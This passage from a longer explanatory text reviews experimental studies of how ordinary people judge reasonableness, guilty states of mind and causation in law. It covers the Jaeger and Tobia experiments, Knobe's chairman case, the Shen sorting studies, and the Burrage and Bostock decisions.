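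People might have been responding to the contrast between cases, so Jaeger also analysed the first case each person read on its own. Of the 43 people whose first case had the 90% figure, 32 found the company negligent, compared with 23 of the 56 whose first case had the 10% figure. So the effect of common practice does not depend on people comparing cases.

The first experiment could also be criticized because the percentages differed by a factor of nine and the costs only by a factor of three. In the second experiment, Jaeger made the difference in cost much larger. For a precaution that cost $100,000, for example, the expected loss was either $900,000 or $11,111. Common practice again had an effect, though a smaller one, while cost had almost none.

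### Was cost really irrelevant?

Jaeger concludes that participants' judgments "never depended on whether precautions were cost-justified", but the first experiment was too small to show this. His published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 2.6 points for the effect of cost. The result is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect half as large as that of common practice. If cost changed scores by 1.1 points, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about one time in three.

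The second experiment is more informative. Its interval runs from about −1.5 to 1.1 points, even though the costs differed widely. In both experiments, Jaeger compared the two effects directly and found that common practice had significantly more influence. This is good evidence that cost mattered less than common practice in these cases, but not that cost had no influence.

Jaeger's *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025) reported five later experiments with 1,046 participants, who read simple cases that described in plain language the burden of a precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss. They judged defendants more harshly when the precaution cost less than the expected loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore goes too far when it summarizes his work as showing that cost-benefit considerations do not affect lay judgments of reasonableness.

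But the Hand formula did not fully explain the participants' judgments. They also judged defendants more harshly as the expected loss rose, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost, and the probability of harm influenced them most. A 10% chance of a $500,000 loss and a 1% chance of a $5 million loss are equivalent under the formula because both have an expected loss of $50,000, but Jaeger's results suggest that lay people would judge the 10% risk more harshly. Participants still gave risk extra weight even when he told them exactly what a cost-benefit analysis recommended.

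Jaeger calls this a Kantian effect, since Kantians care more about the risk a person imposes than about the expense of avoiding it. The judgments fit that view better than a purely economic one, but they do not show that participants were thinking about freedom and equality. A likely accident is also easier to foresee, and people may blame someone more for ignoring an obvious danger.

### How common does a precaution have to be?

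If people judge reasonableness by common practice, they could apply either the average standard or the aspirational one. Two further experiments in Jaeger's 2021 article left out the costs and varied only the share of others who would have taken the precaution (0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 90%). Negligence scores should jump at around 50% if people apply the average standard, but at a much lower share if they apply the aspirational one, because then it is enough that the most careful people would have taken the precaution.

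Neither jump clearly appeared. Sixty participants judged companies that had decided against a precaution, and their average score rose from 10.9 at 0% to 12.0 at 25% and 15.8 at 90%. Jaeger describes the relationship as mostly linear. Ten participants' verdicts fitted the aspirational standard, five participants' fitted the average standard, and the other 45 participants' fitted neither.

The score at 0% is more revealing than the missing jump. It is near the middle of the scale, so many participants found the company negligent even though nobody in its position would have taken the precaution. Neither the average nor the aspirational standard allows that verdict, but Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* does. As under the legal rule, common practice affects lay people's verdicts but doesn't settle them.

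The last experiment had 53 participants and concerned individuals instead of companies. Most cases involved a failure to see, hear or remember something, or to react quickly enough. The average score was only 6.6 at 0%, rising to 9.9 at 50% and 13.7 at 90%. The verdicts of 18 participants fitted the average standard, and those of four fitted the aspirational one.

People may be more forgiving of someone who misses what everyone else would have missed than of a company that chooses not to pay for safety. But the two experiments differed in both the kind of defendant and the kind of mistake, so they cannot show which difference mattered. With so few participants, it is also hard to tell a steady rise from a jump.

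### Between the average and the ideal

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, asked about amounts instead of verdicts. The law often requires a reasonable amount of something, such as a reasonable time to accept an offer or a reasonable attorney's fee. Each participant estimated the average, ideal, reasonable or "legally reasonable" amount.

Participants put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks and the ideal delay at 7. Their mean estimate of the legally reasonable delay was 10 weeks, between the two but closer to the ideal.

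For the time a customer has to return a product, the average was 4 weeks, the ideal was 6 and the reasonable period was 5. The ideal was above the average here and below it for trial delays, but in both cases the reasonable amount fell between the two, so people were not simply choosing a low number or a lenient one. The ideal had a weight of 70% for trial delays and 50% for product returns, which suggests that no single formula covers every case.

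Tobia found the same pattern for loan interest rates, construction delays and the number of loud events held each year on a football field in a residential neighbourhood. The average and the ideal together predicted the reasonable amount better than either did alone. He concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid concept, partly statistical and partly prescriptive, and compares it with normality. He argues that the law should use a hybrid standard too. He also argues that Holmes, despite his reputation, had a similar standard in mind, because Holmes referred to the habits of prudent people rather than of everyone.

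The mean answer could fall between the average and the ideal even if no individual has a hybrid concept. If 30% of participants took "reasonable" to mean average and answered 17 weeks, and 70% took it to mean ideal and answered 7, the mean would be 10. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to look at the distribution of individual answers or ask the same person for the average, ideal and reasonable amounts. Jaeger also points out that the account leaves open what makes an amount ideal. One participant might name the fairest delay before a trial, another the most efficient, and a third the shortest that a court could manage.

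How people use "reasonable" in ordinary writing gives some independent evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baumgartner and Kneer (2025) studied the word in a corpus, a large collection of texts, and found that it behaves like a word for a thick concept. Such a word both describes and evaluates, unlike "table", which only describes, or "good", which only evaluates. A standard example is "cruel", which describes someone as causing suffering and also condemns him for it.

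This supports the view that reasonableness is neither purely statistical nor purely prescriptive, but not Tobia's more specific claim that it lies between the average and the ideal. The word "cruel" also both describes and evaluates, yet a cruel act does not lie between average and ideal behaviour. The descriptive part of "reasonable" could likewise be something other than what is common, such as being open to reasons.

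### Do the findings fit together?

Jaeger describes the lay standard as partly empirical, and Tobia describes it as partly statistical, so their conclusions are compatible. Jaeger's results also fit a standard that is only partly empirical. In the first experiment, 42% of participants found the company negligent even when only 10% of others would have taken the precaution and the precaution cost more than the expected loss. These participants may have compared the company with an ideally careful one, as Tobia's account would suggest. But every case ended in an injury, and people tend to judge an action as less reasonable when it turns out badly, so the outcome may explain some of these verdicts.

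The weak effect of cost need not count against the hybrid account, because people may not think the ideal precaution is always the efficient one. If a juror's ideal trucking company is one whose chemicals never burn anybody, then buying reinforced trucks is ideal whether they cost $25,000 or $75,000. A change in price would then alter neither the average nor the ideal, so the hybrid account would predict no effect of cost. The larger experiments of 2025 suggest, however, that people's ideal depends somewhat on cost.

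Nobody can confirm this from the existing data, because the two sets of experiments measured different things. Tobia asked about quantities, which can easily fall between the average and the ideal. In Jaeger's experiments, the company either bought the reinforced trucks or didn't, and participants judged it either negligent or not. He never asked them what an ideal company would have done. A new experiment could combine the two methods by telling jurors how common a precaution is, asking them how close it comes to the ideal, and checking whether both predict their verdicts.

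Another possible explanation for the effect of common practice is that people treat it as evidence of what is prudent, as courts do, without believing that whatever most people do is reasonable. If 90% of trucking companies buy reinforced trucks, a juror may infer that the danger is well known and the price affordable. Jaeger gave participants the costs and risks, which should have left them less to infer. But some participants may have relied on the percentage anyway, because it is easier to understand than a comparison between a price and an expected loss.

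Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, argues that the evidence as a whole counts against treating the lay concept of reasonableness as either intuitive cost-benefit analysis or a demanding moral criterion, and favours an intermediate standard that combines descriptive and prescriptive norms. The case against pure versions of either account is strong, but the evidence for one particular mixture is weaker. Common practice, cost, probability and people's ideals have each mattered in at least one study, and researchers have not yet measured them all together.

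### What kind of person do people imagine?

Jurors may also have to decide how much the reasonable person should resemble the defendant. As Jaeger explains, courts compare a seven-year-old with a reasonable seven-year-old, a doctor with a reasonable doctor and a blind person with a reasonable blind person, but they usually make no allowance for cognitive disabilities. In 1996 the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied the ordinary standard to a teenage girl with cerebral palsy who functioned at the cognitive level of a preschooler. In some harassment cases, courts have asked what a reasonable woman would think.

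*How to make a reasonable person* (Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, 2026) studies which of a defendant's features ordinary people keep when they imagine a reasonable person in the same situation. It uses 11 stories about negligence, self-defence and provocation. In one, Franklin, who has been to jail for abusing his wife, Nadia, comes home drunk, screams that he will kill her some day and starts hitting her, and she shoots him.

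Each story gave the defendant 15 features. Five were demographic (Nadia is 34 and has red hair), five were dispositions (she is timid and collects vinyl records) and five were actions (she grabbed the revolver). In the first experiment, 150 people rated the features on seven-point scales. A third rated how relevant each feature was to the outcome, a third rated how much control the defendant had over it, and a third rated how normal it was. Participants rated actions as far more relevant and somewhat less normal than demographic features or dispositions.

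In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues divided 200 new participants into four groups of 50. One group chose the features that a reasonable person would share with the defendant, and another chose the features that a reasonable person would not have. A third group chose what to change to undo the harm. The last group saw a series of jurors who each imagined a different reasonable person, such as "a reasonable woman" in Nadia's case, and rated whether each imagined person was the right kind to consider.

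Participants kept 59% of the features and changed 6%, and 95% of those they changed were actions. Each extra point of normality multiplied the odds that people would keep a feature by about 3.7. People were more likely to change features that were abnormal, relevant to the outcome and under the defendant's control.

To make the defendant reasonable, people mostly changed the same features that others changed to undo the harm (r = 0.84). But the defendant's control over a feature predicted only whether people changed it to make her reasonable, not whether they changed it to undo the harm. People seem reluctant to call someone unreasonable for something she could not help, even if it contributed to the harm.

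The importance of normality fits Tobia's comparison between the two concepts but adds little support for it. Wu and colleagues asked "how normal" each feature was, which participants could take to mean how common it was, how acceptable, or both. The researchers also did not vary normality while keeping the rest of a story the same, so other differences between the features may explain part of the result. And a participant who said that a reasonable person would also have red hair probably meant only that red hair is not unreasonable.

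Participants who imagined being jurors answered a question closer to the one courts face. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave an average rating of 68 to a generic reasonable person, 55 to one who shared a demographic feature with the defendant and 52 to one who shared a disposition. They gave higher ratings when the shared feature was normal or relevant to the outcome, and slightly lower ratings when the defendant had more control over it.

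Many of the answers about shared features were close to 0 or 100, a sharp division that the averages don't show. Wu and colleagues have not yet determined whether this is because people disagree about the same feature or because they accept some features and reject others. If people disagree about the same feature, two jurors could accept every fact of Nadia's case and still compare her with different people.

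## When do ordinary people say that a harm was intended or known?

A civil jury can find a company negligent without deciding what anyone there was thinking, but most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which jurors have to infer from what the defendant did and said. Under the Model Penal Code, that state of mind is purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence.

In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) explain the difference between knowledge and recklessness using the example of a hunter who kills a bystander while shooting at a bird. The same hunter can illustrate all four categories.

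| State of mind | The Code's test | How the hunter kills the man |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is his conscious object | He wants the man dead and shoots him |
| Knowledge | He is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause the result | He wants only the bird, but shoots through the man to hit it |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He shoots at the bird over the man's head and hits the man |
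| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk | He shoots at the bird without noticing the man, whom a careful hunter would have seen |

The hunter who shoots through the man does not want him dead, so he acts knowingly but not purposely. Knowledge and recklessness differ in how likely the hunter thinks the death is. Knowledge requires practical certainty, but the Code gives no percentage for it. A negligent hunter is unaware of the risk. Criminal negligence requires more than the ordinary carelessness that makes someone liable in a civil case. Colorado's jury instruction, for example, requires a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take.

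Under the Code, proof of a more serious state of mind satisfies a requirement for a less serious one. A hunter who kills knowingly is therefore guilty of any homicide offence that requires only recklessness.

### What depends on the difference?

The Code treats a purposeful or knowing killing as murder and a reckless one as manslaughter, and many states punish the two very differently. When Shen and colleagues wrote, a knowing killing in Colorado was second-degree murder, with a mandatory prison sentence of 16 to 48 years. A reckless killing was manslaughter, which carried two to six years but did not require prison. A jury's choice between "knowing" and "reckless" could therefore change a prison sentence by at least ten years, and in the extreme case could mean 48 years in prison rather than probation.

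Jurors often face this choice because, in almost all states, a defendant can ask the judge to tell them about lesser offences that the evidence might support. A jury in a murder trial may therefore also have to consider manslaughter. Most codes make the distinction less sharp by treating a killing as murder if the recklessness was extreme enough. But Morris Hoffman, a Denver trial judge and co-author of the article, has found that juries in homicide cases are rarely instructed on this rule.

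The distinction between purpose and knowledge usually matters much less, because either is enough for murder under the Code. But philosophers and psychologists have studied this distinction the most, using cases of harm that someone foresees but does not want.

### The chairman and the environment

In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman. In one, a vice-president proposes a new programme that will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. In the other story, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent.

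Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Philosophers call this difference the side-effect effect. In both stories the chairman knew what would happen and acted to make a profit. Researchers have since given similar stories to professional judges and to language models.

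Knobe argues that moral judgment is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. On his view, people who treat the two chairmen differently are using "intentionally" correctly, because whether someone acted intentionally depends partly on whether the outcome was good or bad.

Other researchers think that blame distorts how people apply a concept that has no moral content. On this view, participants disapprove of the chairman, and "intentionally" is the only word they are given that condemns him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde argue that the lay notion of intent reflects a bias that the law should try to eliminate.

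Both explanations predict the same percentages, so Knobe's experiment gives no reason to prefer either one. Edouard Machery objects that Knobe has no principled way to separate competence with a concept from other influences on how people use it. The same difficulty arose about objective probability in the story of the flooded strawberry farm, where participants' judgments converged when they could compare the two endings. But if people compared the two chairmen and still judged them differently, bias could still be the explanation, because they might blame the chairman who did harm as much as before.

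The difference might also come from the attitude participants see in the chairman rather than from their moral judgments. Most people would want to avoid harming the environment, so someone who says he doesn't care about harming it seems willing to do harm. Someone who says the same about helping it just seems uninterested. Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle (2010) support this account with evidence that judgments of intention vary with how much the person seems to want the outcome.

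Guglielmo and Malle also let participants choose from several descriptions of what the chairman did. When "knowingly" was available, few participants chose "intentionally" as the best description. H. L. A. Hart took a similar view of a man called Barrett, whose actions caused deaths that he foresaw but did not want. Hart thought Barrett killed his victims knowingly rather than intentionally, but that it would be misleading to say he killed them unintentionally. Knobe's participants could answer only yes or no, so they could not choose "knowingly".

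But people who prefer "knowingly" may still find "intentionally" acceptable. Mott and Solomon (2026), in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, review evidence that ordinary people regard acting knowingly as one way of acting intentionally. Hart regarded it as an alternative to acting intentionally. Florian Cova and colleagues (2012) argue that "intentionally" has at least three meanings, depending on whether people contrast it with "carelessly", "unwillingly" or "accidentally". The chairman didn't harm the environment by accident, so in that sense he harmed it intentionally. Sean Laurent and colleagues instead attribute the effect to the wording of the question, because participants can differ over what "intentionally" modifies. Someone might say yes because the chairman intentionally started a programme that he knew was harmful.

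### What does the side-effect effect mean for a jury?

The chairman who harms the environment acts knowingly in the Code's sense but not purposely. A juror who took "purposely" to mean the everyday "intentionally" would probably get this wrong. In most cases the mistake would not change the verdict, since knowledge would be enough, but it would matter for a crime that requires purpose. Courts have also used "intentionally" in more than one way. In some older decisions acting with foreknowledge was enough, and by that standard the 82% who called the harm intentional were right about the law.

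Criminal juries judge harmful side effects rather than helpful ones, but the harms vary in size. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) found that people more readily describe a side effect as intentional when the harm is greater. Thomas Nadelhoffer has argued that if moral judgments affect decisions about intention, a defendant charged with a serious crime is less likely to get a fair assessment.

Several studies have found that people are also more willing to say someone knew about a bad consequence than about a good one, even when the person had equally strong evidence for both. Nadelhoffer found a similar difference for the word "knowingly". This could matter more to a defendant than the dispute about "intentionally", because a terrible outcome could make jurors more willing to say the defendant knew, and so to convict of murder rather than manslaughter. But these studies do not show how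 often that would happen, because a bias detectable in an experiment can still be too small to change most verdicts.

### Can people tell knowledge from recklessness?

Shen and colleagues wrote 150 short stories about a man called John to test whether people sort and punish states of mind as the Code assumes. The stories covered 30 situations, each in five versions. Only the middle sentence changed between versions, to show that John had acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or without fault. In one situation, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail, and two cyclists crash into them. In the reckless version, he is keen to start his carpentry and leaves the planks there, although he is aware of a substantial risk that cyclists will hit them. Nine professors of criminal law classified 84% of the stories as the researchers had intended.

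Each participant read 30 stories, one from each situation, so no one saw two versions of the same event. In the first experiment, 196 American adults rated how much John deserved punishment, from 0 to 9, without seeing any legal definitions. They gave the highest ratings to purposeful harm, lower ratings to negligent harm and the lowest to blameless harm, with clear gaps between the three. This order held for harms of every size, from coffee spilled on junk mail to a death.

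Participants punished knowing and reckless harm about equally, less than purposeful harm and more than negligent harm. Average ratings for the knowing and reckless versions differed significantly in only six of the 30 situations, and in one of those six, participants punished John more in the reckless version. Shen and colleagues also showed the legal definitions once to 96 people and throughout the task to another 97, but neither group reliably punished knowing harm more than reckless harm.

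People may be able to tell the two apart but think they deserve the same punishment, or they may be unable to tell them apart. To find out which, the researchers asked 201 people to match each story to one of five definitions on the screen, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants correctly identified 88% of the blameless stories and 78% of the purposeful ones, but only 50% of the knowing, 48% of the negligent and 40% of the reckless ones.

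In the last experiment, 150 people sorted 15 stories and then chose punishments for 15 others. Shen and colleagues conclude that participants most likely punished knowing and reckless harm alike because they could not distinguish the two. But even participants who had sorted at least three quarters of their stories correctly did not punish knowing harm significantly more than reckless harm. Some people may therefore see the difference and think it unimportant. The experiment may also have had too few of these more accurate participants to detect a small difference in punishment.

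The wording of the stories may also be partly responsible. Some described the reckless John as realizing that harm was "very likely", which is close to "almost positive", one of the phrases used to convey knowledge. In others the reckless John "simply doesn't care", or decides to take the risk. The descriptions of the knowing John contained no such phrases, so participants may have punished the reckless John for his callousness. The professors' high accuracy shows that experts could identify the right legal categories from the stories, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

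### Do earlier studies agree?

Laurence Severance, Jane Goodman and Elizabeth Loftus (1992) asked 46 undergraduates to rank four versions of an incident by how much punishment each deserved. The students could reliably distinguish only intent from negligence, the two extremes, and legal definitions did not help.

In the 1990s, Paul Robinson and John Darley found much closer agreement with the Code. In all six of their scenarios, including cases of property damage and sex without consent, participants assigned more punishment at each step from faultlessness to knowledge. The participants read the four versions of each scenario together and in order, which made the differences easy to see. That probably helped them, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Severance's students also saw all four versions. Severance's study had only 46 students, though, so it could easily have missed differences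 between neighbouring categories.

Most of these participants were students or people the researchers' students knew. Justin Levinson later gave four ambiguous crime stories to undergraduates in Beijing and at two American universities. In three of the four stories, neither group chose the states of mind expected under the Code. On average, the Chinese students chose more culpable states of mind than the American students did, and they were more likely to convict for attempted murder. The American findings therefore may not describe how people elsewhere understand the same categories.

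### From sorting stories to reaching verdicts

Participants chose among five categories, while a juror has to decide whether the prosecution has proved one particular state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. A sorting rate of 50% therefore does not mean that juries get half their homicide verdicts wrong. Many juries also never have to choose between categories, because the facts point clearly to one. Only two of the 30 situations involved a killing, but participants did no better on those, correctly sorting about 50% of the knowing and reckless versions.

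The task was easier than a juror's in one respect, because the stories stated what John was thinking. No witness can testify that a defendant consciously disregarded a substantial risk, so jurors have to infer it from the defendant's conduct and the surrounding circumstances. The experiment therefore cannot show whether real juries sort better or worse than its participants, but it does show that a jury instruction cannot be relied on to teach the difference just because it gives the Code's definitions.

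In *The Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) extended the research with more than 1,600 further participants and found that even small changes in phrasing could significantly alter how people evaluated a case. They worry that this may already have led to miscarriages of justice, but their evidence is about how people respond to wording, and they do not identify any wrongly decided case.

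### Does it help to mention both categories?

A judge who explains "knowingly" does not always explain "recklessly" too. Mott and Solomon ran five online studies in the United States in 2017 to test whether this affects jurors. In most of them, participants read about Joseph, who steals a car and flees from the police at around 90 miles an hour. He crosses to the wrong side of a highway with few cars on it, hits another car and kills its driver. The facts come from a Massachusetts case in which an appeals court upheld a conviction for reckless homicide.

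Participants imagined being jurors in Joseph's trial for second-degree murder, which required that he had knowingly caused the death. Some read only about knowledge, while others also read about recklessness and learned that it was not enough for a conviction. In the last study, Joseph was an amateur racing driver who caused a fatal crash, and the researchers tested whether mentioning negligence affected judgments of recklessness.

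| How participants answered | Number of people | Term they judged | Applied it when it stood alone | Applied it when the less serious term also appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from a list | 202 | Knowingly | 73% | 17% |
| A separate yes or no for each term | 198 | Knowingly | 58% | 34% |
| The same, with legal definitions for only half the participants | 317 | Knowingly | 54% | 34% |
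| Yes or no to "knowingly" only | 243 | Knowingly | 57% | 44% |
| Yes or no to "recklessly" only | 243 | Recklessly | 66% | 48% |

In the first study, participants who saw both terms had to choose one, so many may have picked the better fit. In the second study, participants could say yes to both. Of the 35 who said that Joseph had acted knowingly, 30 also said that he had acted recklessly. The share who said "knowingly" still fell by 24 percentage points.

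The fourth study addressed another possible explanation, that people call Joseph's act knowing because they want to condemn him, and stop doing so once they can call it reckless instead. This time participants were asked only about knowledge, so they could not call the act reckless. Mentioning recklessness still reduced the share who said yes, though by less than before. The result was only just significant (p = 0.047), so Mott and Solomon combined it with a nearly identical study. Among the 536 participants in the two studies, the share fell from 59% to 46%, which is stronger evidence.

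Mott and Solomon conclude that "knowingly" and "recklessly" are contrast sensitive, meaning that people understand each more narrowly when they have a less serious alternative in mind. The studies do not rule out that participants also took the judge's mention of recklessness as a hint about the right answer. The contrast does not seem to have made people more lenient towards Joseph, since average blame in the additional study was about 6.5 out of 7 whether or not the instructions mentioned recklessness.

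The legal definitions had no detectable effect. The researchers estimated that, with or without the definitions, about 43% of participants would say Joseph acted knowingly. A brief mention of recklessness therefore changed the answers more than the legal definition of "knowingly" did.

This could affect trials, since judges and lawyers have some freedom in wording jury instructions. Some federal courts already use contrasts. The model instruction of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, contrasts acting knowingly with acting because of "mistake or accident". That may give jurors a broader idea of knowledge than a contrast with recklessness would, but nobody has tested this on real juries.

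Mott and Solomon say that their studies cannot determine which instruction produces more accurate verdicts. They chose facts that made knowledge arguable but less plausible than recklessness. But to have known under the Code, Joseph would have had to be practically certain that he would kill someone, and a driver on a nearly empty highway could well have expected to get away. So the contrast probably moved participants closer to the Code in this case. If a defendant really was practically certain, the same contrast might lead jurors to miss it.

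Seeing the categories together can change how people sort them, but it doesn't make them reliable at it. Participants in Shen's sorting experiment had all the definitions and still misclassified half of the knowing stories.

The effect could be larger in a trial where the jury can also convict of manslaughter, because people choosing from an ordered set of options tend to favour the middle one. A juror who is unsure whether to convict of murder or acquit may settle on manslaughter as a compromise, whatever she thinks the defendant knew.

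### Is recklessness enough for punishment?

*Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) reports more favourable results. With little or no training, Americans eligible for jury service applied the Code's categories largely as its hierarchy assumes. But they tended to think recklessness was enough to justify punishment where legislatures and courts tend to require knowledge. They disagreed with the law about how guilty a person must be before the state may punish him, rather than misunderstanding what "knowingly" means.

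A juror with this view may be tempted to find knowledge where there was only recklessness, so that a blameworthy defendant does not go free. Mott and Solomon's second study suggests that many people resist. Of the participants who read about both categories, 94% thought Joseph had acted recklessly, and they knew that recklessness was not enough for a conviction. Only 34% said he had acted knowingly. Real jurors might find it harder to acquit someone who had killed a person, especially if there was no lesser charge.

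Shen and colleagues suggest several reforms if further research confirms their findings. Legislatures could abolish the distinction between knowledge and recklessness, perhaps only for homicide. But legislators may have good reasons to punish knowing killers more severely, even if jurors struggle to identify them. The distinction also gives prosecutors and juries an option between murder and acquittal.

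A less drastic reform would be to redefine knowledge so that it describes someone who does not want the harm but is willing to cause it for some other purpose, like the hunter who shoots through the man. Shen and colleagues point out that this might make knowledge harder to distinguish from purpose. A contract killer who cares only about his fee, for example, still kills on purpose. But confusing the two would usually do less damage, because they generally lead to the same liability.

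## What do ordinary people count as a cause?

Even a defendant who wanted someone dead is guilty of murder only if he caused the death, and a negligent company pays only for harm its carelessness caused. American courts usually split this causation requirement into factual cause and proximate cause.

Suppose a driver runs a red light, hits a cyclist and breaks his leg. The standard test of factual cause is whether the harm would have happened but for the driver's conduct. If she had stopped, the cyclist would have ridden past safely, so running the light was a but-for cause of the injury. But he would also have avoided the injury if a friend had not delayed him with a phone call that morning, or if the driver's grandparents had never met. The call and the grandparents' meeting are therefore but-for causes too, yet nobody thinks the friend or the grandparents should pay.

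A proximate cause is a but-for cause that the law treats as close enough to the harm for liability. Running the light qualifies, and the phone call does not. Cases are harder when something else goes wrong afterwards. If a surgeon sets the cyclist's leg badly and leaves him with a limp, the driver may argue that the surgeon's mistake is a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. In *Thompson v. Fox* (1937), a Pennsylvania court rejected this argument in a case where a driver had fractured a person's hip. It reasoned that doctors are human and sometimes careless, so the law treats their ordinary mistakes as part of the original injury.

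The but-for test can also exclude too much. Suppose two drivers run the light from opposite directions and hit the cyclist at the same moment, each hard enough to break his leg. The leg would have broken even if only one of them had hit him, so neither driver is a but-for cause. Courts usually make an exception and hold both responsible. In a 1902 Massachusetts case, two speeding motorcyclists passed a horse on either side and frightened it, and the court held both liable for the plaintiff's injuries. In such cases, many courts ask whether each defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a phrase they rarely define.

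### "Results from" and "because of"

In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court interpreted a law that sets a 20-year minimum sentence for a drug dealer if a death "results from" the use of the drug. Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after taking it with several other drugs. Medical experts testified that the heroin contributed to his death, but could not say that he would have lived without it. The Court held that "results from" requires but-for causation, at least where the drug would not have killed on its own, so the 20-year minimum did not apply to Burrage.

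The Court based this partly on how people talk. Justice Scalia compared two baseball games in which the first batter hits a home run. He wrote that if the batter's team wins 1–0, everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run, but if it wins 5–2, a reader would be surprised to read that in a newspaper.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court applied the same but-for test to Title VII, the federal law that forbids employers to fire someone "because of" sex. A Georgia county had fired Gerald Bostock after he joined a gay softball league. Justice Gorsuch wrote that an event can have many but-for causes, and that sex only has to be one of them. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would have kept a woman attracted to men, changing the employee's sex would have changed the decision. The test narrowed liability in *Burrage*, where many drugs contributed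 and perhaps none was necessary, but widened it in *Bostock*, because an employer cannot avoid liability by citing another reason that was also necessary.

Sperino (2023), in *The Causation Canon*, argues that these decisions belong to a new rule of interpretation, under which the Court reads any causal wording in a statute as a but-for test. The Court describes the rule as an old common-law principle, but Sperino finds that it began in 2013 and became certain only in 2020.

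Macleod's *Ordinary Causation* (2019) tested the claim about ordinary usage a year before *Bostock*. Macleod surveyed a nationally representative sample of nearly 1,500 Americans eligible for jury service. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, he randomly assigned them to short vignettes. Participants applied the disputed phrases to the facts. The survey covered causal language from Title VII, the federal hate-crimes law, the drug law in *Burrage* and jury instructions in similar cases.

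Participants' answers followed clear, consistent patterns that contradicted the Court's view that such phrases ordinarily imply but-for causation. Their use of the words was closer to the looser standards the Court had rejected. This undermines Scalia's claim about what competent speakers of English would say, though a court could still defend the but-for test on other grounds, such as the principle that judges should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

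The survey is less informative about the outcome in *Bostock*. People may say that something happened "because of" a factor that made no difference, but they may also refuse to say this about a factor that did, such as the phone call that delayed the cyclist. So evidence that the ordinary phrase does not require a but-for cause doesn't show whether most people would say the county fired Bostock because of his sex.

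### How people choose among causes

Someone might say she is in a good mood because of the sunny weather but not because of the oxygen in the air, although her mood depends on both. Psychologists call this causal selection, and it resembles how the law narrows but-for causes to proximate causes.

Mark Alicke (1992) showed that a person's motive can affect how much others see him as a cause. In his story, John is speeding home when he crashes into another car at an intersection and injures its driver. He is hurrying to hide something from his parents, which is an anniversary present in one version and a vial of cocaine in the other. Participants saw John as more of a cause of the crash in the cocaine version, even though he drove the same way in both. This difference doesn't matter under either of the law's tests, because his speeding was equally dangerous whatever he meant to hide. Alicke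 argues that people want to blame John and exaggerate his causal role to justify blaming him.

The order of events also matters. Barbara Spellman (1997) proposed that people credit each event with the change it makes to the probability of the outcome. Suppose two people each toss a coin and win money only if the coins match. The first coin lands heads and the second tails. Both tosses are but-for causes of the loss, because a different result on either would have produced a match. But the first toss left the chance of winning at one half, and the second reduced it to zero. Spellman's account predicts that people will treat the second toss as the more important cause. When an early event makes the outcome nearly certain, it predicts that they will give most of the credit to that event, even though it did not happen last.

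Spellman's account does not explain the result of a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008). Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, although professors often do. One morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Both people did the same thing, and the problem would not have arisen if either had left the pens alone. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

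In *Proximate Cause Explained*, Knobe and Shapiro (2021) attribute this to the professor's abnormal behavior. An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule about how people should behave, and they argue that people combine both in a single idea of what is normal. For example, when Adam Bear and Knobe (2017) asked people how much television it is normal to watch in a day, the answers fell between the average and the ideal. Tobia found the same pattern in estimates of what is reasonable.

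People favour rare causes as well as wrongful ones, as we would expect if abnormality is what matters. An abnormal event should also make whatever it combines with seem less of a cause, even if nobody is to blame for the outcome. In one experiment, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends while her husband, Bill, gets the right half from a friend. Participants thought Sue was less of a cause of the couple's owning the pair when Bill had stolen his half than when he had bought it. Owning a pair of bookends is harmless, so a wish to excuse Sue cannot explain the difference.

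### A measure of causal strength

Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe (2017) turned this idea into a formula. They assumed that people judge whether an event caused an outcome by imagining how things might have gone, and that people imagine normal events more often than abnormal ones. Sometimes people imagine that the event did not happen and ask whether it was necessary for the outcome, and sometimes they imagine that it did happen and ask whether it was sufficient.

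Causal strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

P(C present) is the probability that someone imagines C happening, which is higher if C is normal, and P(C absent) is 1 minus P(C present). Necessity is the probability that the outcome disappears when C is removed and everything else stays the same. Sufficiency is the probability that the outcome still occurs when C happens but other events can vary.

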